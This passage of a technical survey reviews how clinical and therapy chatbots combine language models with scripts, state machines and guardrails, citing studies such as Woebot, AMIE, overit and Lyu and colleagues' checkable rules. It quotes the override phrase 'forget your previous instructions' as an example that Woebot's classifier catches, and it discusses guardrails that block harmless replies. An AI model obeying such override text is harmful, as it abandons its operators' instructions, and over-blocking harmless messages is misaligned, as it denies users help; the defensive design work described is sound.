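Full scripts take experts a long time to write. For their second study, Sun and colleagues kept the experts' 501 questions and 203 pieces of advice and dropped everything else, including the branches. This left 704 of the 1,876 utterances, or 37.5%.

Their method, "script-strategy aligned generation", uses two model calls per turn. The first reads the conversation and picks one or more of three strategies: ask a question, reflect back what the person has said, or give advice. The second writes the reply. Suppose someone types "I always give up when it rains." If the first call returns "reflection", the second writes its own reply, perhaps observing that bad weather breaks the person's routine. If the first returns "question" or "advice", the second paraphrases something the experts wrote. Sun and colleagues reason that a clumsy reflection does less harm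 than a bad question or bad advice.

The strategy label is a weak form of control, because models often choose a different strategy from the human counsellor's. A fine-tuned GPT-4o matched the human label 63.6% of the time on one collection of counselling transcripts and 47.2% of the time on another, where one utterance could have several labels. The researchers point out that several strategies may be reasonable at the same moment, so a mismatch is not always a mistake. The label also does not specify which of the experts' questions should come next.

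The ten-day field study involved 21 people. Everyone used the scripted chatbot for five days. For the other five, one group used a model with the full script and the other a model with the partial script. The two models received almost the same ratings, including 3.54 for empathy with the full script and 3.70 with the partial one. No difference was significant, but with only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real one. The full-script model did significantly better than the scripted chatbot on five measures, and the partial-script model on only two, empathy and usability.

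Average motivation rose over five days with all three chatbots, from 3.74 to 4.07 with the scripted one, 4.13 with the full script and 4.14 with the partial script. These raw averages differ little between chatbots, but Sun and colleagues, using a statistical model, estimated a gain of 0.11 for the scripted chatbot and about 0.4 for the other two.

Sun and colleagues did not report the share of expert questions that each model asked in the field study, which is the figure a clinic would most need before removing the branches from a protocol with compulsory questions. They also did not measure how much time the experts would save. Writing 37.5% of the text may take more than 37.5% of the effort if the questions are the hardest part.

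### One model call or several

At each turn, a model that follows a script has to judge whether the current step is complete, choose the next step if it is, and write a reply. *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller, 2024) compares doing all three in one model call with using a separate call for each. The paper describes the design as a basic architecture for an "AI therapist".

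Their script has eight sections. In the first four, the chatbot introduces itself, asks how the patient is, explores the problem if the patient wants to, and offers a choice of three CBT exercises. Each exercise has its own section, and the last section ends the session. A section contains several tasks, and the model may spend several turns on them, change their order or answer a question in between. The script also lists which sections may follow each section, but only as text in a prompt.

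Both versions ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each held 50 conversations with simulated patients, and GPT-4o judged whether sections were complete and whether the replies after a change of section made sense.

| Measure | One call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sections complete when the model said so (%) | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| Coherent reply after a change of section (%) | 96.9 | 87.6 |
| Moves the script allows (%) | 86.8 | 94.2 |
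| Time per turn (seconds) | 2.8 | 3.5 |

With separate calls, the chatbot kept more closely to the permitted order but held a less natural conversation. The call that chose the next section gave the writing model new instructions, which sometimes distracted it from the patient's last message. The chatbot sometimes asked "How are you doing today?" after the patient had already answered.

Wasenmüller and colleagues found no clear failures when they read the cases, despite the low completion rates. The judge had usually flagged a small omission, such as not asking whether the patient had any more questions. How much an omission matters depends on the task. A clinic would have to treat a skipped allergy confirmation as a failure.

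The percentages imply about 55 forbidden moves in the 100 conversations. More than 80% of these went from the section that offers exercises straight to the end of the session, nearly always because the patient had rejected all the exercises or asked to stop. The script had no path for either. Ordinary code could have blocked every forbidden move by checking it against a list of permitted ones, but it would then have kept offering exercises to patients who wanted to leave. The better remedy is to add a path for refusal and then enforce the list. Wasenmüller and colleagues leave open whether following the patient or following the script leads to better treatment.

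Later designs divide the work between model and code in other ways. In the chatbot from *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), code defines the steps, but the model determines when a step is complete and calls the function that moves to the next one. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) describes *overit*, a chatbot that applies the script-based approach to distress after a breakup. Menzel and colleagues decided against a single prompt because models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows, and because a model that must both comfort people and challenge their beliefs tends to comfort them instead of challenging them.

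*overit* makes two calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at each turn. One writes the reply and is given detailed instructions only for the current phase. The other checks the last three exchanges for five milestones, such as whether the person has reached a new insight. The program moves through four phases mainly by counting turns, but it stays in the second until the checking call has found a core negative belief, such as "I'll never find love again". The code enforces this condition but relies on the model to judge whether the person has expressed such a belief.

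In a randomised trial with 254 people, distress fell after a week by an average of 9.2 points among those who used *overit* and 3.7 points among those who only answered surveys. About a third of participants dropped out before that follow-up. The control group had no chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the phases and the separate check worked better than a single prompt would have.

### Finishing the steps and doing them well

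*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that uses a single prompt. Behavioural activation is a treatment for depression in which people plan activities that are likely to improve their mood. The prompt divides one session into seven phases: introduction, explanation of the method, finding activities, planning them, solving problems, choosing rewards and closing. For each phase, it gives a goal, a test for completion, and examples of good and bad conversations.

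The model tracks which phase it is in by writing a marker such as "[phase 3]" in its output. In early tests, the model followed the protocol less closely when the prompt was freer, so the team required it to go through the phases in a fixed order. They also repeated the format instructions at the end of the prompt to make the model less likely to deviate from them.

The chatbot ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It held 48 sessions with simulated patients aged 14 to 29 and completed all seven phases in every session. Ten psychotherapists and advanced trainees read the transcripts and rated 14 parts of the treatment from 0 to 6, where 3 counts as satisfactory for a human therapist. The average rating was 4.03, and 13 of the 14 parts scored above 3.

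The chatbot did best on parts with a clear procedure, such as assessing mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98). It did worst on explaining positive reinforcement (2.92), the idea that rewards make an activity easier to repeat, and on encouraging patients to notice how activities affect their mood (3.02). It explained reinforcement satisfactorily in only 27 of the 48 sessions, although it reached that phase in all of them.

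The experts mainly criticized the chatbot's weak clinical reasoning. It often accepted a patient's idea without checking whether it was suitable or realistic. For example, it did not question one patient's proposal of an evening nap as an activity. A therapist might ask about it, since naps can worsen the poor sleep that often comes with depression.

Two sessions show that a phase can be marked complete even when it went badly. In one, the simulated patient asked broad questions about motivation, stress and social skills. In the other, the patient kept asking what would happen if the advice didn't help. The chatbot answered each question but didn't lead the conversation back to the plan, so both sessions turned into question-and-answer exchanges with low scores throughout. Both still count among the 48 complete sessions because the researchers checked completion by looking for the markers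 that the model itself had written.

Completing a protocol and delivering it competently are therefore separate parts of fidelity and need separate measures. *TherapyGym* (2026), a test for therapy chatbots, scores both adherence to CBT techniques and competence in delivering them by automating a scale that trained raters use to assess human therapists. A state machine mainly helps with completion. It could make the chatbot reach the step "explain positive reinforcement" without making the explanation any clearer.

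More detailed instructions may improve competence. Kuhlmeier and colleagues suggest replacing "explain positive reinforcement" with three smaller steps, ending with a check that the patient has understood. They also propose a fixed template for recording mood, rules for unsuitable rewards, and an instruction to acknowledge off-topic questions briefly before returning to the plan. Each change, none of which the team has tested yet, would move the prompt from a list of phases towards a full script.

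Real patients would probably be harder to guide. The experts rated the simulated patients' difficulty at only 1.23 out of 6 and said these patients agreed to suggestions too readily. GPT-4o played both sides of every conversation, which may have hidden misunderstandings. None of the patients openly mentioned suicidal thoughts, so the prompt's crisis instructions were never used. The ratings are also approximate, since a second rater who scored 18 of the sessions agreed only moderately with the first.

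### Teaching the model the script

Fine-tuning can teach a model to plan a reply before writing it. *FiSMiness* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for conversations with people in emotional distress. The training data is a public collection of about 1,300 conversations, labeled with the person's emotion and the supporter's strategy, such as asking a question, reflecting feelings or making a suggestion.

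For each reply, the trained model makes three calls in a fixed order. If h is the earlier conversation and u is the new message, the calls add an emotion e, a strategy g and a reply y:

[h, u] → [h, u, e] → [h, u, e, g] → [h, u, e, g, y]

If someone fears they won't find another job, the model might label the emotion "anxiety", choose "reflection of feelings" and then write a sentence acknowledging the fear. After the reply, everything becomes part of h and the cycle starts again.

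FiSMiness is named after the finite state machine, but its states are stages in producing a single reply, whereas the steps of a clinical plan each last one or more turns and lead towards an outcome. FiSMiness always chooses a strategy before it writes, but no rule stops it from suggesting a solution in its first reply, before it has explored the problem. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it chooses strategies based on the past conversation, without planning what should come later.

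FiSMiness was barely better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data at predicting the human supporter's strategy, scoring 23.7 against 23.2 on a measure based on F1, which combines precision and recall. It was much less likely to overuse a few strategies, with a bias score of 0.40 compared with 0.78. Human raters gave its replies 3.9 for satisfaction, against 2.9 for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5 for GPT-4o. The raters were interns working with the research team, which makes these scores less persuasive.

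Surprisingly, when GPT-4o compared pairs of replies, it preferred those based on emotion and strategy labels that FiSMiness generated itself over those based on human annotators' labels, by 53% to 40%. The benefit may come from the extra stages of generation, or from labels that suit the kinds of reply this model writes well. Either way, the labels do not have to match human choices to improve the reply, which supports Sun and colleagues' view that several strategies can be reasonable at once.

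Developers can also train a model to follow the order of a whole procedure. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) starts with a flowchart, generates artificial conversations that follow all its valid paths, and fine-tunes a model on them. The model then talks with users without a separate program to direct it, which makes it much cheaper to run. This method avoids the shortage of examples that may have held back Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned chatbot.

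For a clinic, training has two disadvantages compared with a prompt. If the fever threshold changes from 38°C to 37.8°C, someone has to generate new conversations, retrain the model and repeat the tests, whereas editing a prompt takes a few seconds. It is also harder to tell which step a trained model has reached. Wasenmüller and colleagues chose prompts partly for this reason.

### The same protocol in a prompt and in code

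Few studies directly compare a model that has the full protocol in its prompt with one whose steps through the same protocol are controlled from outside. *DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) does this for a first session of CBT, divided into 11 stages. Both versions used GPT-4o-mini and talked with simulated clients. One had the whole protocol in its prompt and decided when to move to the next stage. In the other, a program gave the model only the current stage and its goal.

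The program scores each client reply r against the goal g of the current stage. The score G adds the similarity between the two texts to the probability that the reply implies the goal has been met:

G = similarity(g, r) + P(r implies g)

The program rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1, then moves on if G is at least 0.8 or the stage has reached its maximum number of turns. Zhang and colleagues measure success by averaging the last score from each stage. The version with the whole protocol in its prompt scored 0.48 with anxious clients and 0.38 with depressed ones. The version with outside control scored 0.78 and 0.77, respectively.

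The measure strongly favours outside control, because the program uses the same score to decide when a stage may end. If a stage scores low, the program keeps it open and gives the client another chance, whereas the model with the full prompt never receives the score. The controlled version also sent more messages, about 65 per session compared with 50 for the full-prompt version. The full-prompt average was exactly 50 for both kinds of client, so a fixed limit may have cut those sessions short.

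Zhang and colleagues' main system also uses reinforcement learning to choose an intention for each reply, such as offering support or identifying feelings. It raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.84 with fewer than 50 messages. But in a tuning test with the setting they later adopted, 39% of stage changes happened because the turns had run out, so the code moved the session forward even though the client had not met the goal.

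Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested three kinds of customer service, with 200 conversations in each condition. In one version, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, LangGraph, a common software framework, tracked the current step and gave the same model new instructions at every turn. A language model scored the results.

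| Task | Steps in the procedure | Failures with the procedure in the prompt (%) | Failures with outside control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking travel | 14 | 11.5 | 24 |
| Technical support for Zoom | 14 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5 | 17 |

Dennis and colleagues argue that outside control may have helped earlier models but that frontier models no longer need it. Their result is a serious challenge to hybrid systems, especially as most of the clinical experiments used GPT-4o or weaker models. Outside control can also make a conversation worse. One reason may be that new instructions distract the model from what the person has just written, as the incoherent replies in Wasenmüller and colleagues' version with separate calls suggest.

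The result may not carry over to clinical protocols, because the consequences of an error are so different. A judge that rates the quality of a conversation may still give a high score when a question is missing, if everything else goes well. The Zoom failure rate of 0.5% would be excellent for technical support, but if depression check-ins left out the question about suicidal thoughts at the same rate, one patient in 200 would not be asked it.

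### What code can guarantee

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a language model should not control sequence and branching, however capable it is. These operations are correct only if they happen exactly as specified, and a system that samples its output from probabilities can't guarantee that. Writing and interpreting language don't require the same exactness, because many answers can be acceptable.

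If E is the set of moves the protocol allows, code that looks up every move in E has zero probability of making a forbidden one, as long as the code is correct. When a model chooses, each move has some probability ε of being forbidden. Better models and prompts can make ε very small, but the risk still adds up over many moves, as it does with skipped questions.

Testing can't establish that ε is zero, just as AMIE's 100 chats without a safety stop could not show that one would never be needed. A new version of the model also requires new tests. By contrast, a reviewer can read every row of a small transition table and know which moves are possible.

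Code can provide this guarantee only if it controls the moves themselves. A program that only checks Kuhlmeier and colleagues' phase markers could stop the model from jumping from phase 3 to phase 5, but it would still accept a session in which the model wrote all seven markers in order and did little of the work. In the therapy chatbot with 12 coded steps, Elahimanesh and colleagues require at least two user messages before the conversation can leave the step about emotions. Code can fully enforce that rule without ensuring that the person feels heard.

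In the fever plan, code can guarantee that the program never enters the advice step while the temperature field is empty, that it treats 38.5 as higher than 38, that the patient receives the referral word for word, and that the log records the program's actual step. A prompt can include all four requirements as instructions, and a strong model will usually follow them.

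## Off-topic messages and checks on replies

Code can keep the fever plan from moving on to advice while the temperature field is empty. But the program still has to respond when it asks for the temperature and the patient replies, "Can I shower with this thing in?" Designers have four main options for handling off-topic messages like this.

| Option | A message it suits | What happens to the plan | Main risk |
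|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and return | "Can I shower with this thing in?" | The program saves the step and resumes it afterwards | The saved step may be out of date |
| Redirect | "Can you help with my tax return?" | The plan stays where it is | A symptom may look like small talk |
| Open a free conversation | "I need to talk about my diagnosis for a minute" | The plan waits | The conversation may never return |
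| Hand over | "Should I stop my blood thinner?" | A human answers or takes over | Nobody may be available |

### Saving a step and returning to it

A basic state machine needs a separate transition from every step to every side topic, so 130 steps and 10 topics require 1,300 extra transitions. The social chatbot described in *Emora* (2020) instead uses one global table of topics that the conversation can enter from any step. Before a digression, the program can save the current step at the top of a list called a stack. When the digression ends, the program removes the top step from the stack and resumes there.

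*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with a language model. The system, from the chatbot software company Rasa, stores each task as a "flow", a short list of facts to collect and actions to take. The language model translates each message into commands, such as starting a flow, filling a field, answering from a knowledge base or handing over to a human. Code carries out the commands, then continues whichever flow is on top of the stack.

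In the fever plan, the shower question would change the stack like this.

| Event | Stack, top item first |
|---|---|
| The program asks for the temperature | Fever plan, at "ask for temperature" |
| The patient asks about showering | Shower question; fever plan, at "ask for temperature" |
| The program answers and asks for the temperature again | Fever plan, at "ask for temperature" |
| The patient gives a reading of 38.5 | Fever plan, at "send to urgent care" |

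Code saves the current step of the fever plan during the digression, so the language model doesn't have to track it. By contrast, Lee and colleagues' catheter chatbot switches from its script to retrieval when an answer is unclear, and it has no rule for returning to the script.

One message can produce several commands. For example, "It's 38.5, and can I shower?" would fill the temperature field and start the flow that answers the shower question. Since the newest flow runs first, the patient would read about showering before getting the referral to urgent care. A clinical system therefore needs a priority rule that puts the referral first.

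In Rasa's system, the model's commands can fill fields and add flows, but they can't directly delete or change a flow already on the stack. Bocklisch and colleagues argue that this prevents a malicious user from talking the model into overriding a task. The model could still do harm by misreading a message, for example if a feverish patient writes "never mind" and it chooses the command that requests cancellation of the current flow. Developers can rewrite the routine that handles cancellations, so a clinic could make it ask once more for a reading before dropping the fever plan.

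A saved step can also go out of date. If the patient mentions chest pain while asking about showers, the program should not return to the thermometer step. If the patient comes back the next morning, the program may need to start yesterday's question over. Before resuming, the program should update the record and check that the saved step still applies.

Without a stack, the model itself has to return to the workflow after an interruption. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 27 voice model configurations in artificial conversations from ten industries, including healthcare. Each model received its instructions and the conversation up to an interruption, then produced the next reply. If the caller had switched topics, the model had to deal with the new request and steer back to the workflow without mixing the two. Between 65% and 90% of replies met all the criteria,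 depending on the model. OpenAI's models had more trouble when the caller simply said "mm-hm", correctly continuing the interrupted sentence only 7–31% of the time.

Salimi and colleagues also had a model judge compare each reply with one from GPT-4o Audio on how well it advanced the task. Of the 26 other configurations, 24 won less often as conversations grew longer. A model that started by winning half its comparisons would win about 26% after 20 more turns at the average rate of decline for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and about 42% at the average rate for closed models. GPT Realtime 2, which had the highest score, showed no decline. These scores are relative to GPT-4o Audio, so they don't show how often a model loses its place altogether.

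How the system words its return to the task also matters. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) gives the example of a user who remarks, while booking a train, that train journeys are enjoyable. One model ignored the remark and continued the booking, while GPT-4o acknowledged it but offered no concrete next step. A model trained further on pairs of better and worse replies acknowledged the remark and then recommended a train. In a hybrid system, code selects the temperature question as the next step, and the model only has to connect it smoothly to the answer about showering.

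### Redirecting, talking freely and handing over

Redirection suits requests the chatbot has no reason to answer. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) recommends replies that acknowledge the question and then return to the task, instead of a stock refusal. In its example, a customer trying to send money abroad asks how banks choose their security questions. The chatbot answers that the questions protect the customer, then goes back to resetting the customer's password.

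The program first has to recognise when a message is off topic. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) trains classifiers for this on examples written by a language model, so developers can build a classifier before they have any users. The paper leaves conversations of several turns to future work. This is a serious gap for clinical use, because a reply such as "Tuesday" answers the question "When did the fever start?" but looks irrelevant on its own.

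A classifier can also be too strict. Lu and colleagues found that real patients often raise new health concerns in the middle of a consultation. Many of those messages would have been off topic for the question the doctor had just asked, and some would have been important. A safer design checks every message for symptoms before deciding whether to redirect the patient.

Some patients need to talk before they can answer questions. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes a GPT-4o chatbot that opens with free conversation and then, within 20 turns, begins the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question test for depression. Afterward, the user can talk for as long as they like. The limit prevents the opening conversation from delaying the questionnaire indefinitely, but changing the subject at turn 20 could cut off someone who has just begun to describe something painful. A program could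 allow a few extra turns in that case, up to a fixed limit.

A chatbot can hand over a conversation only if someone is available to take it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two existing arrangements. ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a consensus reply. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, assigns every conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The second arrangement also lets doctors catch bad answers to questions the chatbot didn't flag as difficult, but it takes far more of their time.

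### Woebot's guardrails

A system can choose the right way to respond to an off-topic message and still generate unsafe text, so many systems check messages with an input guardrail before the model and replies with an output guardrail after it. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes one chatbot that bypasses ChatGPT and sends prewritten text about crisis lines when a message suggests a risk of self-harm. Another, Clare R, uses a separate model to screen messages in both directions and deliberately flags more messages than necessary for human review. A ready-made filter may not be enough, since *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries.

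The most detailed test of such guardrails with users comes from Woebot, the scripted therapy app. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, compared the scripted app with a version in which a language model wrote some of the replies. Each free-text message in the generative version went through these checks:

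1. A classifier looks for concerning language, meaning a clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a mention of having done so recently. If it finds any, the message never reaches the language model, and the user can open a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier decides whether the message is on topic. Unrelated questions, gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions" count as off topic, and the program steers the user back to the exercise. Requests for help and understandable typos count as on topic.
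3. The program puts the message into a prompt with fixed rules. The model must not diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions. If it can't answer, it must apologise and repeat its request.
4. Microsoft's content filter checks both the prompt and the reply for harmful content such as hate, sexual violence and self-harm.
5. Code checks that the reply has the required format and contains no word from a banned list. Only then does the user see it.

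The format check also gives some protection against manipulation, because a model that has stopped following its instructions will probably fail to produce the expected tags. But steps 4 and 5 can't reliably catch polite, well-formatted medical advice. To prevent such advice, the design depends mainly on the model following the rules in its prompt.

Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and saw no violations. In October and November 2023, the trial randomly assigned 160 US adults to the generative version (81 people) or the scripted one (79) for two weeks. Both had the same small set of features, including a mood check, an exercise for challenging negative thoughts and a gratitude journal. The generative version ran mainly on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3-generation model that is now very old.

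| Measure | Generative version | Scripted version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reflected accurately | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction (8–32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot after three days (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond after two weeks (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Sessions per person | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Exchanges per person | 267 | 342 |

The first row shows how often users agreed with the chatbot's summary of their problem. The scripted version has to fit each problem into a list of categories, such as relationships, sleep and money worries (Woebot Health, 2024), while a language model can restate the user's own words. In the published example, a user is depressed after a stressful day, the chatbot says the stress seems to have left them feeling down, and the user answers "pretty much". People rarely reject a paraphrase of what they have just written, so the measure favours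 the generative version. The gap is still large, and a user whose problem is put in the wrong category could get the wrong exercise.

Better summaries did not make people more satisfied or strengthen their bond with the chatbot. Woebot Health's own account of the trial also reports that symptoms fell in both groups, with no difference between them. The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful difference on any of these measures. Participants also couldn't tell which version they had, and about two-thirds of each group believed it was the generative one.

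### What zero failures can prove

After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies. They looked for medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions, and found none. They noted four undesirable replies. Three were in Spanish, all sent in one session to a user who had written something like "bien". The fourth, sent to a user who had said only that they felt "hungover", said that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

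None of the four broke a rule on the reviewers' list, although the paper's discussion of its limitations calls the Spanish replies "a guardrail break". The hangover reply is more worrying, because it could encourage someone with a drinking problem. It passed because no rule prohibited it. A perfect score therefore means that the model followed the rules its developers had thought of.

Even for those rules, zero failures leaves room for a low failure rate. Let p be the probability that a reply breaks a rule. If replies are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,207 is (1 − p)²²⁰⁷. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

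p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2207) ≈ 0.0014

The trial's results are thus compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.14%, or one reply in 740. At that rate, a service that sends 100,000 replies a day would break a rule in about 136 of them.

The replies were not independent, however. They came from at most 81 people, or about 27 replies each. Someone who keeps asking about tablets gives the model many chances to break the same rule, while someone who only fills in the gratitude journal gives it hardly any. The three Spanish replies show how one person can account for most of the problems. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size from the number of replies n, the number per person m, and the correlation ρ between replies to the same person:

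n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the 2,207 replies would be as informative as about 610 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to 0.49%. With ρ = 1, the maximum, they would count as 81, and the bound would be 3.6%. A trial with no failures can't show which value of ρ is right.

The result also comes from a fairly low-risk group, since the trial excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. Even so, the concerning-language classifier flagged messages from at least 17 of the 81 people in the generative group. Campellone and colleagues do not report how many concerning messages it missed.

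All of the paper's authors worked for Woebot Health, and the reviewers belonged to the study team. The reviewers therefore had an interest in a favorable result, though the rules were specific enough that outsiders could repeat the review. A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody tested the same model without the guardrails. The prompt alone might have prevented every failure, or one of the classifiers might have prevented most of them. Campellone and colleagues suggest testing the layers separately. Such a study should also count how often each layer blocks a harmless message.

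### The cost of stricter checks

A banned-word list is easy to inspect but misses most bad advice. A model judge can assess meaning, but its decisions are harder to predict. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built an output guardrail that combines the two approaches. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled its four rules:

- If the user is in crisis or mentions self-harm, the reply must include a crisis resource.
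- If the user's difficulties are at least moderate, it must refer them to a professional.
- It must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine it names.
- If the user mentions self-harm or disordered eating, it must not affirm the behaviour or supply a numerical target.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from late 2024, answers 16 factual questions about the user's message and the reply. One question is whether the reply contains 988 or 911 (the US crisis and emergency numbers), and code replaces the model's answer to it with the result of a text search. Code then applies the rules and either lets the reply through, adds a line with a referral, or replaces the whole reply with a fallback message.

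The researchers used a solver, a program that searches for logical contradictions, to prove that the rules have certain properties, and checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. As with a transition table, the guarantee holds only if the model has the facts right.

Lyu and colleagues compared the guardrail with a model judge that used the same Llama model and rules but did not receive the text search result. The two agreed on only 104 of 294 conversations. Of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, the judge flagged 55 as needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a crisis resource, it answered yes for 54. The model could evidently find the resource but applied the rule badly, which is a good reason to apply the rule in code. However, the judge had a lower rate of false crisis alarms than the guardrail (28.4% compared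 with 48.1%).

The guardrail also became stricter than intended when the team revised it to include the clinicians' decisions and reworded the questions sent to the model. On 500 borderline health prompts, most of them probably harmless, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16%. The new rules accounted for only six of the 50 additional blocks. The rest came from the reworded questions, which more often led to answers the program could not use. In those cases, the program defaults to the more dangerous possibility. The clinicians chose to keep this default after seeing how many more replies it blocked.

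When a guardrail wrongly flags a harmless message, a user who has just described a problem may get a stock message instead of a response to it. Teams that change a guardrail's prompt should rerun their tests on harmless messages as well as dangerous ones.

### AMIE without medical advice

The version of Google's AMIE that Vedadi and colleagues built in 2025 takes a patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. It leaves diagnoses and recommendations tailored to the patient, such as tests, medicines or referrals, to a physician who reviews the case later.

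The system runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash and questions the patient in phases, like the version that Saab and colleagues tested. At the end, it summarises what it has learned rather than presenting a diagnosis, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

Patients want to know what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may offer a diagnosis. The prompt forbids this, but Vedadi and colleagues did not consider that sufficient. They added a guardrail agent, a separate use of Gemini with its own instructions, to check every reply before the patient sees it. If the agent finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn to limit the patient's wait. A designer also has to decide what to send if the last rewrite still contains advice, and a fixed sentence would be the safest choice.

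The agent's prompt defines individual advice and gives 11 labelled examples from a set of earlier AMIE conversations. The agent correctly classified 95.96% of other turns from that set. This figure is hard to interpret because, if most turns contain no advice, a classifier could score well while missing much of the advice. It is also not always clear what counts as individual advice, and the three medical students who labelled the turns agreed only 80% of the time.

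The main test used 60 invented cases. Actors presented each case by text chat to AMIE, to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and to an early-career primary care physician. The clinicians had the same instruction as AMIE not to give individual advice. One independent physician rated each conversation for breaches.

| Rating | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
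|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice | 54 (90.0%) | 55 (91.7%) | 43 (71.7%) |
| In between | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Definite individual advice | 0 | 3 (5%) | 9 (15%) |

In one borderline case, AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. Some of the clinicians' breaches were much clearer. One physician ended a chat about epilepsy medicine in pregnancy by announcing a blood test that the supervising physician had not yet approved. When a patient asked AMIE whether the problem could be cancer, it acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities.

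AMIE kept to the rule about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and better than the physicians. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they normally give advice as part of their job and had no training for this unusual task. AMIE had no definite breach in 60 conversations, but its true rate of definite breaches could still be as high as 4.9%. The study did not test AMIE without the guardrail agent, so it doesn't show how much this second check improved on the prompt alone.

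While withholding advice, AMIE covered 64.2% of the red-flag symptoms listed for each case, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. A good clinician would not need to ask about every listed symptom, but the result suggests that a system can take a thorough history under a strict output guardrail.

### Physician sign-off

After each chat, AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A supervising physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Reviewing took about 40% less of the physician's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. The physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases.

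Approval puts a licensed person in charge of the decision, but it did not reliably improve the advice. Independent raters found that the physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and worsened them in 21.7%. They also judged that the physicians had not edited 43.3% of the messages appropriately. The physicians did consistently correct invented facts. They had no special training in the task and said that editing the long notes was mentally demanding, so practice and shorter notes might help.

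In Brodeur and colleagues' clinic study in Boston, by contrast, AMIE presented possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, as something to discuss at the appointment. A physician watched each chat and could correct mistakes with the patient as soon as it ended. This corrects errors much sooner than a later review, but it occupies one physician throughout every conversation.

The main danger of later sign-off is delay. Under the published definition, "go to the emergency department now" seems to count as individual advice, because it recommends a course of action for one patient's symptoms. A guardrail that applied the definition literally would remove the sentence and leave the patient waiting for a physician to read the note. Some supervising physicians asked for a direct way to send patients to emergency care, such as calling an ambulance. A system like this needs an explicit exception for urgent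 referrals, and the program must check for emergencies during the chat, before the guardrail can block the warning.

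## Detecting emergencies and leaving the script

A patient may mention chest pain while the program is asking about a temperature, a dressing or an appointment, so escalation has to be possible from every step. The simplest way to provide this is a single rule that the program checks before all its others. Let D be a detector that reads the conversation so far, hₜ, and returns 1 if it finds an emergency. The choice of the next step then becomes:

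- If D(hₜ) = 1, then qₜ = emergency
- If D(hₜ) = 0, then qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, rₜ)

The detector reads the patient's own words, so a symptom can trigger escalation even if the record has no field for it. Code can guarantee that the program acts on the detector's output, but it can't guarantee that the output is correct. If the detector returns 0 for someone who is having a heart attack, the program asks its next question.

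Three rates describe how well a detector works:

- **Recall**, or sensitivity, is the share of real emergencies that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of its alarms that are real emergencies.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.

Lowering the score at which a detector raises the alarm increases recall, but it usually also produces more false alarms.

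### How CLARITY is built

*CLARITY* reports all three rates for a system in use on a nationwide Russian telehealth platform. The system asks people about their symptoms and suggests which specialist to see. It runs on GigaChat, a Russian language model, and its state machine has six broad contexts.

| Context | What the system does there |
|---|---|
| Initialization | Greets the patient and asks for the main complaint |
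| Information collection | Asks about symptoms and medical history |
| Diagnostic hypothesis and routing | Suggests possible conditions and a specialist for each |
| Moderation | Deals with unsafe topics |
| Emergency | Follows a predefined protocol for urgent cases |
| Free dialogue | Answers questions that fall outside the plan |

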